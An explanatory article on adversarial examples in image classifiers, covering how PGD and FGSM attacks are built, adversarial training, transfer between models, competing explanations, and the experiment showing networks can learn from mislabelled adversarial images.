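# Adversarial examples and non-robust features: why they surprised researchers and what they show about learning

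## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it, while a person sees no relevant change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term after finding such alterations for every image they tried on every network they studied. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a network only on altered images with labels that look wrong to any person, and it still classified ordinary photographs well. Researchers have since argued about what the two findings show about learning, particularly whether the weakness comes from the data, the training method or the way networks represent what they learn. Much of that argument depends on how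 researchers make the altered images, how large they allow the changes to be, and how they score the results.

### Images as numbers, classifiers as functions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, giving the intensities of red, green and blue, normally as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most experiments on adversarial examples use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it is stored as 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3), as Krizhevsky documents in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a slightly altered image is a nearby point.

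The other standard dataset, ImageNet, has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, which networks commonly take in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. (Ilyas and colleagues worked with a reduced version, Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.)

A classifier is a function from such a list of numbers to a label. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The simplest kind, as described in the slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), multiplies the 3,072 pixel values by a 10 × 3,072 table of weights and adds ten constants, so it has 30,730 adjustable numbers, called parameters. A neural network also turns pixel values into ten scores, but it chains many such steps with simple nonlinear operations in between. It often has millions of parameters,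 written together as $\theta$.

Fitting the parameters requires a measure of error, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, for an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy: convert the scores into probabilities and take the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction and repeats this over small batches of images, many thousands of times. Standard training applies the procedure to the problem

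$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that images and labels come from and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Nobody has all of $\mathcal{D}$, so in practice the average runs over the training data, 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. A large network can fit those images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, and for that reason the dataset reserves another 10,000 as test data, which play no part in the fitting. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

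### The perturbation budget

Write $\delta$ for the list of 3,072 changes that an attacker adds to an image. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest size of $\delta$ that the rules of an experiment allow, and two measures of size (norms) dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An ℓ∞ bound limits how much each pixel value can change but lets all of them change at once. An ℓ2 bound limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or every pixel slightly.

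The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. On the original scale, this means that no value may move by more than 8 levels. A red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 8-bit image files discard any difference finer than 1/255, so the budget is eight times the smallest change that the file can record. For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255.

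Each number can change only slightly, but the budget permits a huge set of images. If we count only whole levels and ignore values close to 0 or 255, each of the 3,072 numbers has 17 options. A single photograph therefore has $17^{3072}$ images within its budget, a figure with about 3,780 digits.

At this image size, changing every value by the full 8 levels gives an ℓ2 size of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Ilyas and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is 2.3 levels per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly, or about 127 levels if the attacker changes only one value. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues put the expected squared distance between two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 images at 512, which corresponds to a distance of roughly 22.6.

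Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 change that hardly anybody would see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the ℓ∞ norm as a natural notion of similarity and left fuller notions to later work. They also showed that too large a budget makes the test meaningless. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and then no classifier, human or machine, could do well.

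### A targeted attack, step by step

Lecture notes from MIT describe an attack as training with the roles of the image and the parameters swapped. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack adjusts the image and keeps the parameters fixed.

Suppose that the image $x$ shows a dog and the attacker wants the output "cat". The attacker picks cat as the target label $t$ and looks for

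$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(\theta, x', t),$$

the image with the lowest loss for the label "cat" among all those within the budget. Trying every candidate is out of the question. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the slope of the loss instead. For an ℓ∞ budget, one update is

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(s)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(s)}, t)\big)\Big),$$

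where $s$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection back inside the budget. In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside the budget.
2. Run the current image through the network, compute the loss for "cat", and obtain its gradient with respect to the image. This is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value, and the algorithm that computes it (backpropagation) is the one that supplies gradients in training.
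3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project. Any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit, so that the result is still an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a red value of 100 climbs through 102, 104 and 106 to 108 if its slope stays negative. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. A value that began at 253 would stop at 255. But each slope depends on all the other pixel values, which are also changing, so its sign can flip and the value can reverse direction partway through the run.

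This is PGD's advantage over the method it grew out of, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed FGSM as a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio then repeated the step at a smaller size and aimed it at a chosen class, according to *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) contrasts PGD with FGSM, which leaves most of the permitted region unexplored because it changes every value by the same fixed amount.

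An attacker who does not care which wrong label the model outputs can run an untargeted attack. The attacker replaces $t$ with the correct label $y$ and changes the minus sign to a plus, so that the steps raise the loss on the correct label.

With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its length, so that every step covers the same distance, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion whenever its ℓ2 size exceeds $\varepsilon$. Ilyas and colleagues made their altered CIFAR-10 images this way, with 100 steps of length 0.1 and a budget of 0.5. Five steps in a straight line would reach the edge of the budget, so the attacker can use the remaining steps to look for a better perturbation on the edge or inside it.

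PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the untargeted attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended far apart from one another but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment is decent evidence for that, but it cannot rule out an isolated, much worse image that gradient steps never reach.

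### Training against the attack

Once the attack is an optimisation problem, it can go inside the training problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. For each batch, PGD first looks for the worst perturbation of each image. Training then updates the parameters with one gradient step on the perturbed images, using their correct labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the whole min-max loss. The theorem's assumptions do not quite hold here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst perturbation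 only approximately, but the min-max loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

For the CIFAR-10 networks in that work, the procedure needed about eight gradient computations per update instead of the usual one, because it used 7 PGD steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 8. Training on attacks that take less computation can fail to make a network robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an equal mixture of clean images and one-step FGSM images, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained on FGSM images alone overfits to them and shows no resistance to PGD.

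A network with a min-max loss close to zero would be safe from every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks not yet invented. Actual networks fall well short of this.

### Robust accuracy and transfer

Ideally, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this number is an upper bound on the ideal one, because a better attack may be found. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the budget always allows leaving the image unchanged.

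A network's measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A figure for robust accuracy therefore means little unless the norm, budget and attack are given with it.

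Researchers still use twenty-step PGD at 8/255, for example in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026). To compare models, many now prefer AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on that leaderboard. Among them, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reached 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

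Ilyas and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for a standard and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, under ℓ2 attacks:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.5) | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The first network gets about nineteen images in twenty right, and at the larger budget the attack succeeds on every one of them.

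So far, FGSM and PGD have used the gradients of the network under attack. Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to cause errors in another, separately trained model. It lets an attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters train a substitute, run PGD on it, and submit the results to the real target. Researchers usually count any error by the second model as a success, but a stricter count requires that model to output the attacker's target class.

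How often adversarial examples transfer depends a good deal on which model they were made for and which model they are used against. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD, using gradients from three sources. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with the network's own gradients, to 64.2% with those of an independently trained copy, and to 86.0%, barely below the unattacked figure, with those of a copy that had undergone standard training. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for a standard network caused an error rate of 19.6% in an adversarially trained one, compared with 40.9% in the reverse direction.

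## Why did adversarial examples surprise researchers?

By 2013, deep networks were the best image classifiers available, and researchers judged them almost entirely by their accuracy on new photographs. The hard part seemed to be recognising the same thing in images with very different pixel values. A good network could label two photographs of one dog "dog" even when they were taken from different angles. Giving the same answer for two nearly identical photographs looked trivial by comparison. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that arguments for deep networks assumed the network would still give the correct class a high probability for images within some small distance of a training image.

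The assumption had worked well before. It underlies kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that label an input by its similarity to training examples. Vision researchers also relied on it when they used a network's internal activations to measure how alike two images look. Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples had discredited this practice.

According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, Szegedy's team wanted to see what deep networks had learned and was not looking for a security hole. The team searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a different class. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

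### What the 2013 experiments found

The search had no fixed perturbation budget. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces that label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $n$ the number of pixel values. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $t$, using a general-purpose optimiser, and adjusted the weighting until the perturbation was about as small as it could be.

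The team altered photographs of quite different things so that AlexNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, labelled them all "ostrich". Over 64 randomly chosen images, the average distortion (the root mean square of the changes) was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 levels. A network with around a billion parameters, trained without labels on about ten million YouTube images, failed in the same way when the team used it to detect cars.

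Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The networks tolerated large changes in nearly every direction but failed under small changes in a few particular directions, which random testing would almost never find.

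### Why transfer was the hardest part to explain

A network starts training from random parameters, so another run on the same data ends with different ones. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbation needed to fool a network would depend on the chance details of its training run. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recalls that researchers generally expected at first that each adversarial example would work only on the model it was made for.

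To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. All three misclassified only about 2% of unaltered test images. The team then made adversarial examples for each network from the test images, scaled the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, and gave the resulting images to the other two networks.

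| Source of the perturbation | Error of A (first half) | Error of B (first half) | Error of C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Attack on B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Attack on C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Networks A and C shared no training images, yet perturbations computed for A caused C to misclassify images about sixteen times as often as noise of equal size did.

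The transfer rates depend heavily on this scaling. At their original size of about 0.06, the perturbations for A caused an error rate of 26.2% in B and only 5.9% in C, against roughly 2.5% for noise. This is to be expected, because a search for the smallest change stops just past the boundary of the network under attack, and another network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. The networks were also small and had no convolutional layers, and the team had only preliminary observations for AlexNet. The evidence for transfer in 2013 was therefore narrower than the evidence that adversarial examples exist, but the gap between 43% and 2.7% is much too large to be due to chance.

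Goodfellow and colleagues soon found that different models often give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. They made adversarial examples for a deep network trained on MNIST and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier predicted the same digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the two would have matched about 11% of the time.

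Random flaws can't easily explain why the same perturbation worked on both networks. If each network had its own weak points, left by its random start and its particular training images, an attack on one network's weak points should do no better than noise against another. When both networks did fail, they should have no reason to fail in the same way. Networks A and C shared a task, a source of images and a training procedure, so whatever made the perturbation work on both had to come from one of these.

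### Spam filters and malware detectors

Security researchers had been fooling classifiers for almost a decade. Biggio and Roli trace the work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. The spammer misspells the words that count most heavily towards "spam", adds words typical of legitimate mail, and changes as few words as possible so that the message stays readable. Before 2010, researchers were proposing defences such as spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

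From this point of view, a classifier can be both accurate and easy to evade. Standard accuracy is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, but a spammer chooses the input after studying the filter. Researchers in the field did not expect a filter that scored well on last month's spam to do as well against someone trying to get past it.

Some researchers mistakenly believed that nonlinear classifiers might be safe. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli observe that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced a better attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's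 score, much as PGD does. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on PDF detectors that count keywords in a file's internal structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker could not see the detector and trained a substitute on 100 sample files. This was an early case of transfer, although the substitute was the same type of classifier as the target and was trained on the target's labels. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was so flat far from the decision boundary that the gradient did not show the attacker which changes would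 help. The attack on them worked much better when the team added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones.

Security researchers had anticipated the vulnerability and, to some extent, its transfer between models, but not how small the changes could be. A spammer's message has to stay readable, but it can look different from the original. When Biggio and colleagues made a classifier take a handwritten 3 for a 7, they allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. The AlexNet result, with changes of one or two levels per value, surprised researchers in both security and machine learning.

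### Rare pockets and overfitting

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to every image, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this analogy with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's measured accuracy is perfect. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, so an arbitrarily small change to any correctly classified number can make the classifier get it wrong.

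The example proves that perfect test accuracy and universal vulnerability can coexist, but as Tanay and Griffin noted, it does not explain why training would produce such a bizarre function. The usual suggestion was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a small change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. A large upper limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but nothing in the network's weights ruled out a tiny change growing into a large one.

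Goodfellow and colleagues then tested whether adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They moved an image steadily along one adversarial direction and recorded the network's scores. The wrong answers filled a long continuous stretch, which is hard to explain with isolated pockets. Pockets also make it harder to explain why the same adversarial examples fool different networks, since those networks would need pockets in the same precise places.

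Researchers also suspected overfitting early on. A network with more parameters than training images can fit chance patterns in its training set, which might leave odd bends in the boundary between classes. If so, constraining the parameters (regularisation) or averaging several networks should help. Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial examples for linear classifiers under very heavy regularisation. These examples needed a larger distortion, 0.14 compared with 0.062 for a lightly regularised classifier, but the heavier regularisation also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. The group's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and still 87.9% when it targeted only one. If each network had its own quirks, the other eleven should have corrected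 the errors of the one under attack.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite of extreme nonlinearity: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Their argument starts from a linear classifier with a single score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ lists the weights of the $n$ pixel values. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

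$$w\cdot(x+\delta) - w\cdot x = w\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\delta_i.$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign, so that $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. Each term in the sum is then $\varepsilon|w_i|$. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the total shift is

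$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each value. About half of the terms push the score up and half push it down, so the expected shift is zero. Its typical size is the standard deviation, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$ if the weights are of similar size. The worst perturbation therefore beats a random one by a factor of

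$$\frac{\varepsilon m n}{\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $n = 3{,}072$ values. With a budget of 8/255 and weights of average size 0.01, the worst perturbation moves the score by 0.96, about 55 times as much as a random one, which typically moves it by 0.017. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the factor is about 388. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that people have poor intuitions about high-dimensional spaces because in three dimensions we never see hundreds of tiny effects add up to a large one.

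Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that are linear over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, a single FGSM step should be enough to fool it, and the method's success was the main evidence for the theory:

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
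| Deep network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on mistakes |

These budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is 64 grey levels, which anyone can see, although Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is fair because the pixels in these images are essentially either black or white. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with the 8/255 used in later work. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example used a much smaller change of $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which is a single level on that network's input scale. It made the network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

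The RBF network in the last row responds strongly only near certain points in the input space, so it is far from linear. It also made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence in them. However, it generalised poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks of this sort, those that resisted attack could not even fit their training data well.

Linearity also gave the first real explanation of transfer. A perturbation only has to point broadly along the gradient and be large enough, and many directions meet the first condition. Two models trained for the same task on different samples should learn similar weights, for the same reason that they both generalise, so a perturbation in one direction can fool both. The 84.6% agreement between the deep network and the linear classifier fits this explanation well. The figure for the RBF network was lower, at 54.3%, but still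 far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explained every shared mistake.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score $w \cdot x$ grows with the number of pixels, just as the worst-case shift $\varepsilon m n$ does, so the shift relative to the score stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at both sizes. The perturbations needed to fool the classifiers in 99% of cases looked equally strong to the eye at both sizes, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

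This objection refutes part of the linear argument. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ between the worst perturbation and a random one still holds, because that comparison does not depend on the score. Linearity therefore explains why networks can tolerate noise and still be vulnerable to attack, but not why the worst perturbation is so small compared with the real differences between classes.

Tanay and Griffin make the same point with a second example. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half pale, which would change a person's answer too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and the images have 10,000 pixels.

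Their own explanation concerns where the boundary between the classes runs. Images of real things fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary at all. Images from two classes are like two groups of dots on a sheet of paper, and the boundary is like a wall standing upright between them. If the wall is tilted until it lies almost flat, while the line where it meets the paper stays fixed, every dot is still on its correct side and accuracy has not changed. But each dot can now reach the wall by moving a very short distance off the paper.

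The tilt barely reduces accuracy, even when the data vary a little in the extra direction. In one calculation, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the classes. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it shrinks the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt of the boundary to overfitting. They replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. A regularised classifier misclassified some of these and stayed within 3 degrees of the ideal direction. Without regularisation, the classifier fit every noisy image and ended up about 87 degrees off. Its adversarial examples then looked like those of deep networks, with faint, meaningless speckle. On real MNIST digits, weaker regularisation also gave a greater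 tilt and stronger adversarial examples.

They suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of this and that suitable regularisation might cure it. They acknowledged that nobody knew what kind would work, since the standard kind stopped helping even their linear classifiers when they rescaled the pixel values first. The idea also does not easily explain transfer. Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset may share the directions in which images hardly vary, but they have different chance patterns to overfit, so it is not obvious why their boundaries should tilt the same way. The geometric picture lasted longer than the overfitting hypothesis. Kim, Seo and Jeon conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

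### The view by 2018

Researchers had not yet agreed on an explanation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) listed boundary tilting and linearity alongside several newer proposals. One was that adversarial examples result from networks' inherent uncertainty about their predictions. Another was that training stops moving the decision boundary away from an image once the network classifies it correctly, which can leave the image close to the boundary. Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

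Most of these accounts treated adversarial examples as defects, separate from whatever made the networks accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues had compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they work well on real data but fail on inputs that do not occur in it, and called knowledge of the flaw "an opportunity to fix it". The survey also reported a claim that networks with higher accuracy on clean images tend to be more robust, which would mean that ordinary improvements in accuracy were already making networks more robust. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues wrote that the prevailing view had treated adversarial examples as "aberrations" caused by the high dimension of the input space or by chance fluctuations in the training data. On that view, researchers could pursue robustness separately from accuracy, through better regularisation or by cleaning up a network's inputs and outputs. Biggio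 and Roli counted more than 150 papers on attacks and defences in two years.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the model families in use might be "intrinsically flawed", because the linearity that made them easy to train also made them easy to fool. But they hoped that better optimisation methods would one day train networks that were less linear and more stable. If the problem were only a flaw in the models, the perturbation that makes a model label a dog as a cat would contain nothing useful for recognising real cats. The retraining experiment of 2019 tested that assumption.

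## What happens when a network is trained on mislabelled adversarial examples?

Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples as training data, each labelled with the class the attack had aimed for. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10% right, the best of the resulting networks classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

### From one dog to a new training set

The experiment begins with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, which has had standard training on CIFAR-10. One photograph of a dog then goes through these steps:

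1. Choose a target class, here "cat".
2. Run PGD on the photograph until the trained network confidently outputs "cat". The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, so a person still sees the same dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat" and put it in a new training set. The original stays out.
4. Do the same for the other 49,999 training photographs.
5. Take a fresh network with random parameters and give it standard training on the new set alone.
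6. Test the fresh network on the 10,000 ordinary test photographs, scored against their true labels.

In the new set, the images labelled "cat" show trucks, frogs, ships and dogs. All they have in common is that PGD pushed each of them towards "cat" on the first network. The fresh network can recognise the unaltered cats in the test set only if pictures of real cats already contain something like what PGD added to the training images.

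The procedure for Restricted ImageNet was the same, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. If the attack spreads the change evenly across a 224 × 224 photograph, each colour value shifts by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Random and fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues built two versions of the new training set. For the random-target set ($\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$), they drew each image's target at random from all the classes. One in ten targets matches the image's own class, so about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images keep their correct label and the other 45,000 are mislabelled. Overall, the labels are uncorrelated with what the images show.

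In the fixed-target set ($\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$), all 50,000 images are mislabelled by the same rule. Each image gets the label of the class after its true one in the dataset's list, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". Trucks, the last class, are labelled "airplane", the first.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
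| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing evenly among the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet would score about 11%, but that baseline is a little too low because the classes are very uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories, so if each category has equally many test images, a network that recognised only dogs could score about 58%. Neither altered training set would teach a network to answer "dog" every time, since "dog" is not the most common label in either. Still, the uneven classes make the 64.4% score harder to interpret, and the CIFAR-10 figures are clearer evidence.

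The fixed-target set gives the lower accuracies but is the stricter test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why with a single visible feature $f$ that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Write the true class as $y$ and the target as $t$, both coded in the same way, and suppose that an attack can move $f$ by at most 0.1. After the attack, $f = y + 0.1t$. With random targets, $y$ and $t$ are unrelated, so the average of $t \cdot f$ is

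$$\mathbb{E}[t\,y] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[t^2] = 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.$$

The visible feature now has a slight positive correlation with the assigned label. A classifier that uses only this feature, with any positive weight, will get every ordinary cat and dog right. A network trained on the random-target set could therefore do well on ordinary images without using any pattern that people can't see.

With fixed targets, $t$ is always $-y$, and the average becomes $-1 + 0.1 = -0.9$, so the visible feature is strongly associated with the wrong class. A network that learned the visible rule from the fixed-target set (things that look like dogs are "frogs") would fit its training data perfectly and score 0% on the ordinary test set. By comparison, 43.7% is a remarkable result. It makes sense that this is below the 63.3% for random targets, since the visible features here favour a wrong answer, while with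 random targets they have little effect.

To see how much each kind of pattern had influenced the network, Ilyas and colleagues scored it again using shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. The network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images, the shifted label for 16.2%, and some other wrong label for the remaining 40% or so. It had learned some of the visible rule but relied more on the faint patterns, even though the visible rule was enough to fit every training image.

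The researchers also repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in place of the standard one. An attack within the same size limit seldom changes such a network's answer, so it should add little that is typical of the target class. The fresh network's accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed targets. In the fixed-target case, it gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images, as expected if it had learned mainly from what the images show. The effect therefore depends on perturbations that fool a standard network, since wrong labels and small pixel changes do not produce it by themselves.

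The accuracies could be inflated if the test set influenced the choice of training settings. The team searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other options, and could not use images held back from an altered set to tell which choice would work best on ordinary photographs. As a safeguard, the team also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that other researchers had collected. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%, both higher than expected from the usual drop in accuracy between the two test sets.

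### What the earlier explanations predicted

Most earlier accounts implied that the fresh network would fail. If adversarial examples lie in rare pockets peculiar to one network, the altered dog images contain patterns that reflect that network's flaws. A second network might learn to detect those patterns, but ordinary photographs of cats do not contain them, so it should score about 10% after training on the random-target set. On the fixed-target set, it should learn the visible rule and score close to zero.

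Overfitting leads to the same prediction. Engstrom and colleagues imagine a classifier that puts a large weight on a measurement of the image that happens to match the labels in its training data but is useless for new images. An attacker can change the classifier's answer by changing that measurement slightly. A second classifier trained on the altered images will learn to rely on the same measurement, so it will fail on the test set.

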